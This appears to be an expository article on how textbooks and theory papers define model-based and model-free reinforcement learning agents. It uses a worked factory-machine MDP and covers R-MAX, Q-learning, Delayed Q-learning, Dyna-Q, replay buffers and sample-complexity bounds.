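# Formal Definitions of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents

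## What reinforcement learning agents learn, and how textbooks divide them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Nobody shows it correct behaviour, so it has to find out which actions lead to reward, including rewards that arrive many steps later. Researchers have trained such agents to play board games and video games and to control robots. They usually sort the agents into two families. A model-based agent plans using a description, either learned or given, of how its environment responds to actions. A model-free agent has no such description and learns from rewards how good its actions are, or simply which ones to take.

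Most introductions agree on that much, but their exact definitions differ enough that one well-known algorithm, R-MAX, is model-based under a definition from 2020 and model-free under one from 2026. An example small enough to solve by hand makes the difference easier to see.

### A machine with three states

The usual setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. T and r make up the model of the environment.

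In one example, a factory machine is good, worn or broken. Every morning the agent sees the machine's condition and either runs or repairs it.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | run | 6 | good ½, worn ½ |
| good | repair | −1 | good |
| worn | run | 4 | worn ½, broken ½ |
| worn | repair | −1 | good |
| broken | run | 0 | broken |
| broken | repair | −6 | good |

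A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. "Always run" is a policy. The return is the sum of all rewards from today on, with each later reward shrunk by a further factor of γ:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.8, a reward of 6 received one step from now counts as 4.8 now. The value function v(s) gives the expected return from state s under a given policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) gives the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy.

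Values satisfy a consistency condition called the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Under "always run", nobody repairs a broken machine, so it earns nothing and v(broken) = 0. For the other two states, v(worn) = 4 + 0.8 × (½ v(worn) + ½ × 0), which solves to 6.67, and v(good) = 6 + 0.8 × (½ v(good) + ½ × 6.67), which solves to 14.44.

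The best possible policy has its own version of the equation, in which the agent takes the best next action a′ in every next state s′:

Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q\*(s′, a′)

The solution is to run the machine when it is good and repair it otherwise. The three states are then worth 20, 15 and 10. For the first state, the calculation is 6 + 0.8 × (½ × 20 + ½ × 15) = 20. Repairing the worn machine is worth 15, only slightly more than the 14 from running it.

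### Ten days of data, used twice

An agent that starts out ignorant does not have that table. It has only a record of what happened to it, say these ten days:

| Day | State | Action | Reward | Next state | Q-value after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | run | 6 | good | Q(good, run) = 3 |
| 2 | good | run | 6 | worn | Q(good, run) = 4.5 |
| 3 | worn | run | 4 | worn | Q(worn, run) = 2 |
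| 4 | worn | run | 4 | broken | Q(worn, run) = 3 |
| 5 | broken | run | 0 | broken | Q(broken, run) = 0 |
| 6 | broken | repair | −6 | good | Q(broken, repair) = −1.2 |
| 7 | good | run | 6 | worn | Q(good, run) = 6.45 |
| 8 | worn | repair | −1 | good | Q(worn, repair) = 2.08 |
| 9 | good | repair | −1 | good | Q(good, repair) = 2.08 |
| 10 | good | run | 6 | worn | Q(good, run) = 7.43 |

The last column comes from Q-learning, the standard example of a model-free algorithm. It keeps one number for each pair of state and action, and after every step it moves one of them part of the way towards a target:

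Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The step size α is 0.5, and all six numbers start at zero. On day 7 the agent runs a good machine, earns 6 and finds it worn. Its best Q-value for a worn machine is then 3, so the target is 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 8.4. The update moves the old estimate of 4.5 halfway to the target, to 6.45. The rule uses the one next state the agent observed instead of an average over all possible next states, so it needs no transition probabilities.

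After ten days, "run" has the higher Q-value in every state, so an agent that follows these values always runs the machine. Its expected return from a good start is then 14.44, when 20 is possible. Repairs look bad because the agent tried them on days 6 and 8, when its estimates of a good machine's value were still too low (4.5 and then 6.45). More experience corrects this. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, states that Q-learning becomes optimal in the limit if, among other conditions, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value may never do so, and the usual remedy is to have it act at random with some small probability.

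A model-based agent can use the same ten rows to fill in the environment's table. It ran the good machine four times, and the machine stayed good once and wore down three times. The agent therefore estimates probabilities of ¼ and ¾, although the true probabilities are ½ and ½. It ran the worn machine twice and saw each outcome once, so it estimates ½ for each. It tried each of the other state-action pairs once, so it gives the outcome it saw a probability of 1.

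Next the agent solves the estimated MDP by dynamic programming, which computes values from a model using the Bellman equation. Policy iteration, a dynamic programming method, alternates between computing the values of the current policy and switching to any action that has a higher value under them. Under the starting policy, "always run", the estimated values are 12.5 for a good machine, 6.67 for a worn one and 0 for a broken one. Repairing a worn machine has a value of −1 + 0.8 × 12.5 = 9, which is higher than 6.67, and repairing a broken one has a value of 4, which is higher than 0. The agent therefore switches to repairing in both states. The values rise to 16.875, 12.5 and 7.5, and no further switch improves them. The resulting policy is also the best one for the real machine, but the agent's values are too low because its small sample made wear look more common than it is.

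Value iteration skips the intermediate policies. It starts from any values and sweeps repeatedly through the states, replacing each state's value with the best action's reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, shows that each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so on the estimated machine 34 sweeps starting from zero bring all three values within 0.01 of their exact values. The exact solution inside policy iteration takes on the order of n³ operations for n states, and Ye recommends repeated sweeps there too for problems with around a million states.

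The comparison somewhat favors planning, because the Q-learner used each row only once and three states are easy to count. Models of larger environments are hard to get right, and Abel cites results in which the prediction error of a nearly accurate one-step model grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead.

### Where the textbooks draw the line

The most common short definition calls an algorithm model-based if it estimates the transition probabilities and the reward function, and model-free if it does not. This classifies the two learners above as expected. But value iteration on the machine's true table estimates neither T nor r, because both are given. Taken literally, the definition makes value iteration model-free, which is presumably not intended.

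Abel sorts algorithms into three families by asking "which functions are being estimated during learning?" An algorithm that maintains estimates of T and r is model-based, one that estimates only Q-values is model-free, and one that estimates only the policy is policy-based. Under the short definition, policy-based algorithms would also be model-free.

Abel's model-based example is R-MAX, an algorithm by Brafman and Tennenholtz. R-MAX begins by assuming that every action earns the largest possible reward and leaves the state unchanged. On the factory machine, this makes every Q-value 6 / (1 − 0.8) = 30. The agent plans in this imaginary MDP, acts on the plan and counts what happens. Once it has tried a state-action pair often enough, it replaces the optimistic entry for that pair with an estimate from its counts and plans again. Actions it has not yet tried enough keep their inflated values,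 so the agent tries them. Abel calls the boundaries between his families loose, since many algorithms implicitly do work that resembles building one of the functions they are classified as not building.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto distinguish model-based methods, which rely mainly on planning, from model-free methods, which rely mainly on learning. Sinani, Salma and colleagues (2024) report this distinction in *Towards a Domain-Specific Modelling Environment for Reinforcement Learning* and add that the categories are often blurry. Kang's lecture slides, *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, include the same distinction and a second one, that model-based methods require a model and model-free methods can work without one.

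Those two wordings can classify the Dyna-Q algorithm differently. A textbook chapter, also titled *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, describes the algorithm in full. After each real step, Dyna-Q makes a Q-learning update and records the observed reward and next state in a table. It then makes n planning updates, which are Q-learning updates on transitions drawn from the table. In a maze of 47 states, an agent with n = 0 needed about 25 episodes to reach near-optimal performance, an agent with n = 5 needed about five, and an agent with n = 50 needed only three. Dyna-Q does not strictly require a model, because without the table it is still plain Q-learning. Whether it relies mainly on planning depends on n, since planning makes up half of its updates at n = 1 and 50 of every 51 at n = 50.

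In the chapter, a model is anything that an agent can use to predict how the environment will respond. It can be a list of probabilities or a program that produces only one possible outcome at a time, such as a simulator that rolls a dozen dice.

Ye classifies methods by what is known at the start. Model-based methods are for problems in which the reward function and the transition probabilities are available. When they are not, the agent must interact with the environment and collect data. Ye calls the methods for this case model-free, even when they use the data to "estimate the reward and state transition probability". R-MAX receives neither T nor r and estimates both from counts, so it is model-free on Ye's wording, although it is Abel's leading example of a model-based algorithm. The ten-day planner above is also model-free on Ye's wording.

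I don't think either Ye or Abel is mistaken, because Ye sorts problems by what the designer knows and Abel sorts algorithms by what they compute. Readers could easily miss the difference, since Monte Carlo methods, temporal-difference learning, SARSA and Q-learning, which Ye discusses as model-free, estimate values and so would be model-free for Abel too. Sinani and colleagues fall between the two positions. They describe model-based algorithms as having the model available, but then allow that the agent may have to build it. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2018) surveys the field as the combination of planning and learning. By that description, value iteration with a given model, a central case for Ye, is planning alone.

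Applied to five algorithms, the definitions come out like this:

| Algorithm | Estimates T and r? | Abel | Mainly planning? | Ye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | model-free | model-free | model-free | model-free |
| Learner that adjusts only its policy | model-free | policy-based | model-free | model-free |
| R-MAX | model-based | model-based | model-based | model-free |
| Dyna-Q | model-based | model-based | depends on n | model-free |
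| Value iteration, model given | model-free, to the letter | no learning to class | model-based | model-based |

### What a definition can refer to

Some of this disagreement is about which feature of an agent the label describes. The most concrete candidate is what the agent stores. For the factory machine, Q-learning stores six numbers, while a full model has eighteen transition probabilities and six rewards. One formal definition classifies agents by how this memory grows with the number of states.

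A definition can also restrict what the algorithm observes. Suppose the agent saw only the Q-values for the machine's current condition each morning, not the label "good" or "worn". It could still pick the best action, but it could not distinguish two conditions with equal Q-values, so it could not count transitions between them.

A finished Q-table contains information about the model, even though it has no entry for any part of it. For example, the optimal Q-value of repairing a worn machine is 15, and a good machine is worth 20. Anyone who knows that repair leads to a good machine can calculate the immediate reward for repairing as 15 − 0.8 × 20 = −1. The same calculation can give the wrong answer if the Q-table is unfinished. With the Q-values after day 10, it gives about −3.9.

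Agents can also be classified by their behaviour. Suppose we tell an agent that the cost of repairing a worn machine has risen from 1 to 3. The planner changes that number, solves the problem again and starts running worn machines instead of repairing them. The Q-learner doesn't store the repair cost separately, so it has to pay the new cost a few times before it changes its behaviour.

All of these descriptions can apply either to the learning algorithm, which turns experience into a policy, or to the trained policy itself. With enough data, Q-learning and R-MAX can both arrive at the rule "run when good, otherwise repair". That rule contains no probabilities, rewards or Q-values, and it does not reveal which algorithm produced it. An agent that solves for its action afresh every morning, however, still uses its model when choosing what to do. Large neural networks are harder to classify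 because training can produce internal computations that nobody wrote into the algorithm, and the name of the training method does not establish whether those computations include planning.

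## Defining model-free by how much memory the algorithm uses

A full model of an MDP with S states and A actions stores S²A transition probabilities, one for every combination of state, action and next state, while a Q-table stores only SA numbers. *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Strehl, Li, Wiewiora, Langford and Littman, 2006) uses this difference to define a learning algorithm as model-free if its space complexity is always o(S²A). Space complexity is the memory the algorithm needs, with each stored number counting as one unit. The small o means that this memory, divided by S²A, shrinks towards zero as the environment grows.

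An environment with 10,000 states and 10 actions has 100,000 state-action pairs. A Q-table for it holds 100,000 numbers, and a full transition table holds a billion. At eight bytes per number, the Q-table takes 800 kilobytes and the transition table takes 8 gigabytes. Doubling the number of states would double the size of the Q-table and quadruple that of the transition table.

Strehl and Li admit that it is "difficult to articulate a hard and fast rule" for dividing model-based from model-free algorithms, and they call their own definition "crisp, if somewhat unintuitive". They did not formalize the intuition that model-based algorithms usually keep some information about transitions while they learn, whereas model-free algorithms keep only values. Applying that intuition requires deciding what counts as information about transitions, which their definition avoids by counting stored numbers.

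### Delayed Q-learning

Strehl and Li wanted a definite rule for what counts as model-free so they could state a theorem about the sample complexity of model-free algorithms. They measure sample complexity by the number of mistakes an algorithm makes, whether early or late. A timestep is a mistake if the expected return of the agent's current policy is more than ε below the best possible from the current state. An algorithm is PAC-MDP ("probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes") if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its number of mistakes stays below a polynomial in S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ).

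In 2006, every algorithm with such a proof stored a model and solved it. R-MAX, for example, counts transitions and plans in an optimistic MDP. Ordinary Q-learning had convergence proofs, but these either gave no guarantee after a finite amount of experience or assumed an exploration policy that keeps trying every state-action pair.

Delayed Q-learning, the new algorithm in the paper, fills this gap. It requires rewards between 0 and 1, so no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ). It works like this:

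1. Every Q-value starts at 1/(1 − γ), the highest value possible. The agent always takes the action with the highest current Q-value and never acts at random.
2. Each time the agent takes action a in state s, it adds r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) to a running sum for that pair and adds one to a counter.
3. When the counter reaches m, the agent attempts an update. If the average of the m samples is at least 2ε₁ below Q(s, a), the new Q-value is that average plus ε₁. Otherwise the old value stays. The sum and the counter then return to zero.
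4. Each pair also has a LEARN flag, which starts as true. It becomes false if an attempt fails and no Q-value anywhere has changed since the pair's previous attempt. While the flag is false, the agent collects no samples for the pair. Once some other Q-value has changed, the next visit to the pair makes the flag true again.

We can illustrate the first few updates with the factory machine from the previous section. Its rewards run from −6 to 6, so we add 6 to each and divide by 12 to scale them to between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.8, all Q-values start at 5. Suppose the agent runs the machine whenever two actions tie. Running a worn machine earns a scaled reward of 0.83, and every next state has value 5, so each of the first m samples is 0.83 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.83. With ε₁ = 0.01, the Q-value for running a worn machine falls from 5 to 4.84.

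Repairing a worn machine still has a value of 5, so the agent switches to repairs. After m repairs, that value falls to 4.43, and the agent goes back to running. Every action on a worn machine now has a value below 5, so a later batch of samples for running a *good* machine averages below 5, and its Q-value falls too. Because the initial values are optimistic, the agent tries each action until its value has come down, so the algorithm explores without random actions. The averaging reduces noise, and the added ε₁ keeps the Q-values from falling below the true optimal ones, with high probability.

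Each successful update lowers a Q-value by at least ε₁, and no Q-value can fall below zero. One pair can therefore have at most κ = 1/((1 − γ)ε₁) successful updates. The flags limit the failed attempts as well, to at most SA(1 + SAκ) attempts in total. Strehl and Li use that limit to choose a batch size large enough for all the attempts to be reliable together:

m = ln(3SA(1 + SAκ)/δ) / (2ε₁²(1 − γ)²), with ε₁ = ε(1 − γ)/9

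In the rescaled units, "always run" falls 0.46 short of the best policy when the factory machine starts in good condition. To rule it out, we can set ε = 0.45, which gives the ε₁ of 0.01 used above. With δ = 0.1, κ is 500 and m is about 1.65 million. An agent that makes one decision every morning would take roughly 4,500 years to reach its first attempted update. Strehl, Li and Littman caution in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2009) that such worst-case bounds can be too conservative for MDPs encountered in practice.

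The guarantee is that Delayed Q-learning makes at most about

SA / (ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸)

mistakes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The high powers come from multiplying three quantities. Call a pair inconsistent if its Q-value is more than 3ε₁ above the value that a one-step calculation with the true model would give it. Whenever the agent tries an inconsistent pair, a successful update of that pair follows within 2m more tries, so the agent can try such pairs at most 2mSAκ times. If it is unlikely to reach an inconsistent pair or change a Q-value soon, its values are nearly right along the path it will follow, and its policy is within ε of the best. If it is likely to, the agent may spend on the order of 1/(ε(1 − γ)²) steps for each time this happens. Since κ is also of order 1/(ε(1 − γ)²) and m is of order 1/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴), the product has ε⁴ and (1 − γ)⁸ in the denominator.

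Delayed Q-learning stores a Q-value, a sum, a counter, a time and a flag for each state-action pair, or about 500,000 numbers in the environment with 10,000 states. Its memory use is O(SA), so it satisfies the definition. R-MAX stores on the order of S²A numbers in the worst case. It also takes at least on the order of S²A operations per timestep to solve its model, whereas Delayed Q-learning takes only about ln A with a suitable data structure for finding the best action.

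The theorem about Delayed Q-learning answered Sham Kakade's question of whether learning to act well takes as much experience as learning the dynamics, by showing that it does not. At the time, the best upper bound on the experience needed grew as S²A, about as fast as the number of bits needed to write down an MDP, and the best lower bound grew as SA.

### Small models and large value tables

The definition fits R-MAX and Delayed Q-learning well, but it is easy to find algorithms that it misclassifies, such as Dyna-Q in the maze of the previous section. Dyna-Q's planning table stores one reward and one next state per state-action pair, which is an exact model of the moves it has tried if every move has a fixed outcome. With 10,000 states and 10 actions, the table holds 100,000 next states and 100,000 rewards. Including the Q-table, Dyna-Q stores 300,000 numbers, fewer than Delayed Q-learning.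 Dyna-Q is therefore model-free under the definition, although most researchers would call it model-based.

A model can be smaller still if the environment has structure. Suppose each of the 10,000 states is a four-digit code, and each digit's next value depends only on its current value and the action. The agent then needs 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 probabilities per digit, or 4,000 in all. Each of the billion transition probabilities is the product of four of these. An agent that plans with this model stores far less than a transition table, and the model itself is 25 times smaller than a Q-table. Strehl and colleagues mention that in environments of this type, called factored MDPs, the amount of experience needed can also fall exponentially.

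Because the definition includes the word "always", an algorithm can be model-based even if it needs less memory on some MDPs. For example, if each action can lead to at most five next states, R-MAX can store its counts in about 5SA numbers. It is still model-based, because it would need S²A on other MDPs of the same size.

Some value learners also fail the test. If an unused array of S²A zeros were added to Q-learning, the program would act the same but no longer count as model-free. Counting only the memory that affects the agent's actions would fix this case, but not the case of a learner that keeps S separate Q-tables, trains each on a different part of the data and acts on their average. With 10,000 states, this learner stores a billion numbers that all affect its actions, but none of them is a transition probability.

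The definition also concerns how an algorithm's memory grows with the size of the environment, so it can't classify an agent of one fixed size. With 10,000 states and 10 actions, an algorithm that stores S²A/ln S numbers needs about 109 million of them, yet it is model-free, while one that stores S²A/1,000 needs only a million and is not. In an environment with infinitely many states, S²A is infinite, so any program that fits in a computer uses less memory than that. Strehl and Li left such environments to future work, and a later definition by Wen Sun and colleagues limits what the algorithm can observe instead of what it can store.

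Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, keep the memory definition and attribute it to the 2006 paper and to work by Jin and colleagues from 2018. In their wording, a model-free algorithm needs substantially less memory than the full model, "irrespective of the number of samples collected". The added condition excludes a learner that simply records everything. At four numbers per step, such a learner has stored only four million numbers after a million steps, far below the billion of a full table. Its record passes a billion after 250 million steps, and anyone can compute transition frequencies from it. Without the condition, the label would depend on when we look. (The replay buffer, a record with a maximum size, is a harder case and the subject of the next section.)

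The condition also excludes a more important algorithm. Suppose the agent has a simulator that returns a random next state for any state-action pair. The simplest model-based method draws N next states for every pair, uses their frequencies as estimated probabilities and plans with the result. At most N next states per pair have nonzero frequencies, so the agent can store only those. If N is 400, it stores at most 40 million frequencies instead of a billion. For a fixed accuracy and discount factor, the required N grows only with the logarithm of S, so memory grows roughly as SA log S. That is o(S²A), so this standard model-based method would be model-free under a literal reading of the 2006 definition. If N can be any size, however, the stored frequencies can fill the whole table.

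### Whether less memory costs more data

A definition in terms of memory lets theorists ask whether an agent that stores less needs more experience. The first comparison seemed to favour the model-free side. Strehl and colleagues give these bounds on the number of mistakes, again without constants and logarithms:

| Algorithm | Bound | S = 10,000, A = 10, γ = 0.99, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| R-MAX | S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶) | 10²¹ |
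| Delayed Q-learning | SA / (ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸) | 10²¹ |

Compared with R-MAX's bound, Delayed Q-learning's is better by a factor of S and worse by a factor of 1/(ε(1 − γ)²). Both factors are 10,000 in the example, so the bounds are equal. Delayed Q-learning's bound would be ten times lower than R-MAX's with ten times as many states, and ten times higher with the original 10,000 states and ε = 0.1. Strehl and Li called the trade a net improvement to the extent that the dependence on S and A matters most. The 2009 paper added a lower bound of order (SA/ε²) ln(S/δ), so no algorithm can have a better dependence on S than Delayed Q-learning.

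Delayed Q-learning also benefits more than R-MAX from good starting values. Both algorithms can start from any values that are at least as high as the true ones, instead of 1/(1 − γ). R-MAX's bound depends on how many pairs have a starting value above the optimal value of their state minus ε, while Delayed Q-learning's depends on the total amount by which the starting values exceed the optimal ones. If every starting value is too high by only ε, R-MAX's bound barely falls, but Delayed Q-learning's falls a lot.

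But R-MAX's S²A is only an upper bound. It comes from a proof that requires an accurate estimate of each of the S²A transition probabilities, which planning does not need. A planner uses the probabilities only to compute the average Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′). If V is fixed in advance, the average over N sampled next states has an error of order 1/((1 − γ)√N) regardless of the number of possible next states, so it can be accurate even when the estimates of the individual probabilities are poor.

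The planner's V poses a difficulty because it comes from the same samples and so is not fixed in advance. Chen and colleagues handle this with a leave-one-out argument. For each state s, they imagine a copy of the estimated MDP in which the agent can never leave s and receives a constant reward there. With the right constant, every state, including s, keeps its old value. The copy uses none of the samples drawn from s, so its values depend on them only through the constant. Because the constant is a single number, a grid of N + 1 possible constants is enough to cover it.

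The result is that the simple method above, with a simulator, finds a policy within ε of the best from a total of about

SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples. This matches the lower bound for any method, and the dependence on S is the same as for Delayed Q-learning. Early proofs of this rate applied only to very large samples. As Chen and colleagues recount, Azar and colleagues needed at least S²A/(1 − γ)² samples in 2013, or 10¹³ in the example. Agarwal and colleagues reduced this to SA/(1 − γ)² in 2019, or 10⁹. Li and colleagues reduced it in 2020 to SA/(1 − γ), or 10⁷, below which no method can do better than guessing. Their proof covered a version of the method with small random changes to the rewards, and Zurek and Chen showed in 2025 that the changes are unnecessary.

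For γ = 0.99 and ε = 50, this rate gives about the N of 400 used earlier, when values can be as high as 100. With 10,000 possible next states, at least 96% of the estimated probabilities for each pair are then zero, but the agent can still plan to that accuracy with this very incomplete model.

Theorists call a simulator a "generative model", and it is a model under the textbook chapter's broad definition in the previous section. But Chen and colleagues class Q-learning with a simulator as model-free, because the agent stores only Q-values.

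With a simulator, Q-learning can draw one next state for every pair in each iteration and update all its Q-values together. Chen and colleagues show that it needs about

SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

samples. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this is 100 million draws per pair, when the model-based method needs one million. In the environment with 10,000 states and 10 actions, the totals are 10¹³ and 10¹¹. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so the ratio of 100 is more informative than the totals.

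Chen and colleagues present an MDP with four states and two actions on which plain Q-learning needs on the order of 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) iterations, up to logarithmic factors, so the gap is not due to a weak proof. This lower bound applies when the Q-values start at zero and the step size is either constant or shrinks at a standard rate. With only one action, the same type of update reaches the best possible rate, which has (1 − γ)³ instead of (1 − γ)⁴. The extra factor therefore appears only when the algorithm has to take a maximum over actions.

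The usual explanation is that the maximum of noisy estimates is too high on average. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 9 or 11. The larger estimate is 11 three times out of four, so it averages 10.5. Q-learning uses such maxima in its targets, and the error spreads to other states.

Variance reduction removes the extra factor for part of the range. At the start of each round, the algorithm uses a large batch of samples to estimate the average of a fixed reference value function V̄ at the next state for each state-action pair. In the round's updates, it uses new samples only to estimate the difference between the current V and V̄. The difference is small, so its noise is small too. Wainwright showed in 2019 that this version of Q-learning reaches SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) for every ε up to 1.

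With γ = 0.99 and values as high as 100, an ε of 1 is a strict target. Someone with little data might accept an error of 10 or 20, but Chen and colleagues report that no existing model-free algorithm is known to be optimal when ε is much larger than 1. The model-based method is also optimal at these larger values of ε.

### Learning without a simulator

An agent without a simulator can learn about a state only by reaching it. Chen and colleagues study this setting mainly for episodes of H steps, with transition probabilities that can differ from step to step. A full model then has S²AH probabilities and a Q-table has SAH entries. The researchers measure performance by regret, which is how much less total expected reward the agent gets over K episodes than an agent that follows the best policy from the start. Since each reward is at most 1, regret cannot exceed HK.

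No algorithm can guarantee a regret below the order of √(SAH³K) once K is at least SAH. A model-based algorithm called MVP achieves this, up to logarithms. On the model-free side, Jin and colleagues analysed a version of Q-learning that starts with every value at H and adds a bonus to each target. The bonus is larger for pairs that the agent has tried less often, so it encourages exploration in much the same way as Delayed Q-learning's high starting values. For S = 10,000, A = 10 and H = 100, the bounds compare as follows:

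| Algorithm | Regret bound | Episodes before the bound is below HK |
|---|---|---|
| MVP (model-based) | √(SAH³K) | 10⁷ |
| Q-learning, bonus from visit counts | √(SAH⁵K) | 10¹¹ |
| Q-learning, bonus that also uses variance | √(SAH⁴K), for large enough K | at least 10⁹ |

An agent that learned nothing would satisfy the same bound until the number of episodes passes the figure in the last column. Variance reduction helps here too, by bringing model-free regret down to the best possible rate, but only after what Chen and colleagues describe as an extremely large initial phase.

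The 2006 comparison therefore no longer shows that model-free methods need less data. It compared a bound of about SA for Delayed Q-learning with one of about S²A for R-MAX, but model-based methods turned out not to need the extra factor of S. Both with a simulator and in episodic learning without one, the best model-based methods also need experience proportional to SA, and their dependence on the horizon is at least as good as that of any model-free method. Chen and colleagues say the limits are still not fully known for the 2006 paper's own setting, a single endless run with discounted rewards. Delayed Q-learning still uses less memory and computation than R-MAX.

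Chen and colleagues leave open whether a model-free method can be optimal in every regime and keep its memory advantage. They think the lack of an optimal method for large ε suggests that model-free methods are inherently worse when data are scarce. This seems to be weak evidence, because their lower bound covers only plain Q-learning, and variance reduction has already beaten that bound for small ε. Showing that no such method exists would require a proof about every algorithm with limited memory, including those not yet invented.

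Such a proof is easier to imagine with the memory definition than with the intuition it replaced, because mathematicians can reason about a memory limit for all algorithms at once. But the definition has to include the condition about the number of samples. In an environment with a million states, γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, the simple model-based method needs about 10,000 samples per pair, so its list of frequencies is at most 1% of the size of a full table. The method already uses data optimally and needs much less memory than a full model, but it doesn't count as a positive answer to the open question because its memory keeps growing with the number of samples.

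## Stored experience and the case of the replay buffer

The Q-learner in the factory example used each day's data once and then discarded it. An agent that uses experience replay, a method Lin described in 1992, instead stores each transition (a state, an action, the reward and the next state) in a replay buffer. Between real steps, it draws old transitions at random and applies its learning update to them again. Once the buffer is full, new transitions replace the oldest. The deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues trained to play Atari video games in 2013, represents Q-values with a neural network and learns only from transitions in the buffer.

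Dyna, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1990, also makes extra updates between real steps, but it generates the transitions with a learned model. Dyna-Q, the maze learner from the first section, is a simple version of Dyna.

Researchers usually call Dyna model-based and DQN model-free. Dyna's model takes a state and an action and predicts what follows. DQN predicts only values, and every transition it draws from its replay buffer already includes an action and what followed. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) call another family of buffer-based agents model-free because these agents "do not need to estimate a model of the dynamics".

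If every action has a fixed outcome, however, Dyna-Q's table contains the same transitions as an unlimited buffer, but sorted by state and action and without duplicates. The agents then differ only in how often they draw each transition, since a buffer returns common ones more often. *A Deeper Look at Planning as Learning from Replay* (Vanseijen and Sutton, 2015) says that replay can be seen either as using stored experience as the model or as a way to do without one. The amount of memory used doesn't settle which view is right, because a buffer with a maximum size meets the condition about the number of samples and an unlimited one does not.

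### One algorithm for both

Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, wrote down a generic algorithm that covers both methods. In their terms, a model is a function that takes a state and an action and outputs a reward and a next state. (They leave aside abstract models, a family that includes the later game-playing agent MuZero.) Planning is any extra computation that improves predictions or behaviour without new data. The algorithm repeats two stages:

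1. The agent takes M real steps. After each one it updates its model, and it may also update its values and policy directly.
2. The agent draws P state-action pairs, gets a reward and next state for each from the model, and updates its values and policy with them.

If P is zero, the algorithm is model-free. If P is positive and the agent never updates its values directly in the first stage, the algorithm is purely model-based. If both stages apply the same update, it is Dyna.

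Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that DQN fits too, "if we stretch the definitions of 'model'" to include a replay buffer. Updating the model then means storing a transition, and querying it means sampling a stored one. SimPLe, listed in the table and discussed below, is an Atari agent with a learned model.

| Agent | Model | M | P | Direct updates from real steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | none | 1 | 0 | yes |
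| Dyna-Q, n = 50 | table of last outcomes | 1 | 50 | yes |
| DQN | replay buffer | 4 | 32 | no |
| SimPLe | neural network | 6,400 | about 800,000 | no |

Under the stretched definition, DQN is purely model-based, while Dyna-Q is a mixture. This reverses the usual labels, but *Planning with Expectation Models for Control* (2021) also describes DQN as planning with experience from its memory. Whether the stretched definition is reasonable depends on how closely the results of replay match those of a model.

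### What repeated replay computes

After one pass through the ten days of factory data, the Q-learner's greedy policy was to run the machine in every condition. Suppose the Q-learner now replays the same ten rows in order, with the same step size of 0.5. After one replay, repairing a broken machine has a higher Q-value than running it (0.02 against 0). After a second replay, repairing a worn machine also has the higher Q-value (5.71 against 4.96), so the agent has found the best policy without any new data.

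If the agent keeps replaying and gradually reduces its step size, its values for a good, worn and broken machine approach 16.875, 12.5 and 7.5. These are the values the model-based planner computed from its estimated probabilities. The average update to a Q-value is zero when the Q-value equals the mean target of its rows. Three of the four rows in which the agent ran a good machine end with a worn one, so the worn state has a weight of ¾ in that mean, the same as the planner's estimated probability.

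Sutton and Barto give a smaller example without actions. An observer sees eight episodes over two states, A and B. One episode starts in A, moves to B with reward 0, and ends with reward 0. The other seven start in B and end immediately, six with reward 1 and one with reward 0. There is no discounting. Six of the eight visits to B earned 1, so V(B) should be ¾, but there are two reasonable answers for V(A).

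Monte Carlo estimation averages the returns that followed each state. The only episode through A had a return of 0, so V(A) = 0. This is the best possible fit to the data, with no error for A.

TD(0), the simplest form of temporal-difference learning, moves V(s) towards r + γV(s′) instead. In the batch version, the learner adds up the changes from all eight episodes, applies them together and repeats the process with the new values. With a step size of 0.1 and values starting at zero, V(B) is 0.6 after the first pass and V(A) is still 0. After the second pass V(A) is 0.06, because its update now uses V(B) = 0.6. After 43 passes V(A) is within 0.01 of its final value, ¾.

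We can get the same number from a model. The maximum-likelihood model, the one that makes the observed data most probable, here uses the observed frequencies as its probabilities. A always leads to B with reward 0, and B ends the episode with an average reward of ¾. If this model were right, both states would be worth ¾. Statisticians call this value the certainty-equivalence estimate, because we compute it as if the estimated model were certain. Batch TD(0) converges to this estimate in general if the step size is small enough, although the learner never computes a transition probability.

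The TD answer fits the existing data worse than the Monte Carlo answer does, but it should predict new episodes better if the process is Markov. In a Markov process, what happens after B doesn't depend on whether the episode began in A, so all eight visits to B are evidence about A. If episodes that pass through A end differently from the others, the Monte Carlo answer could be more accurate.

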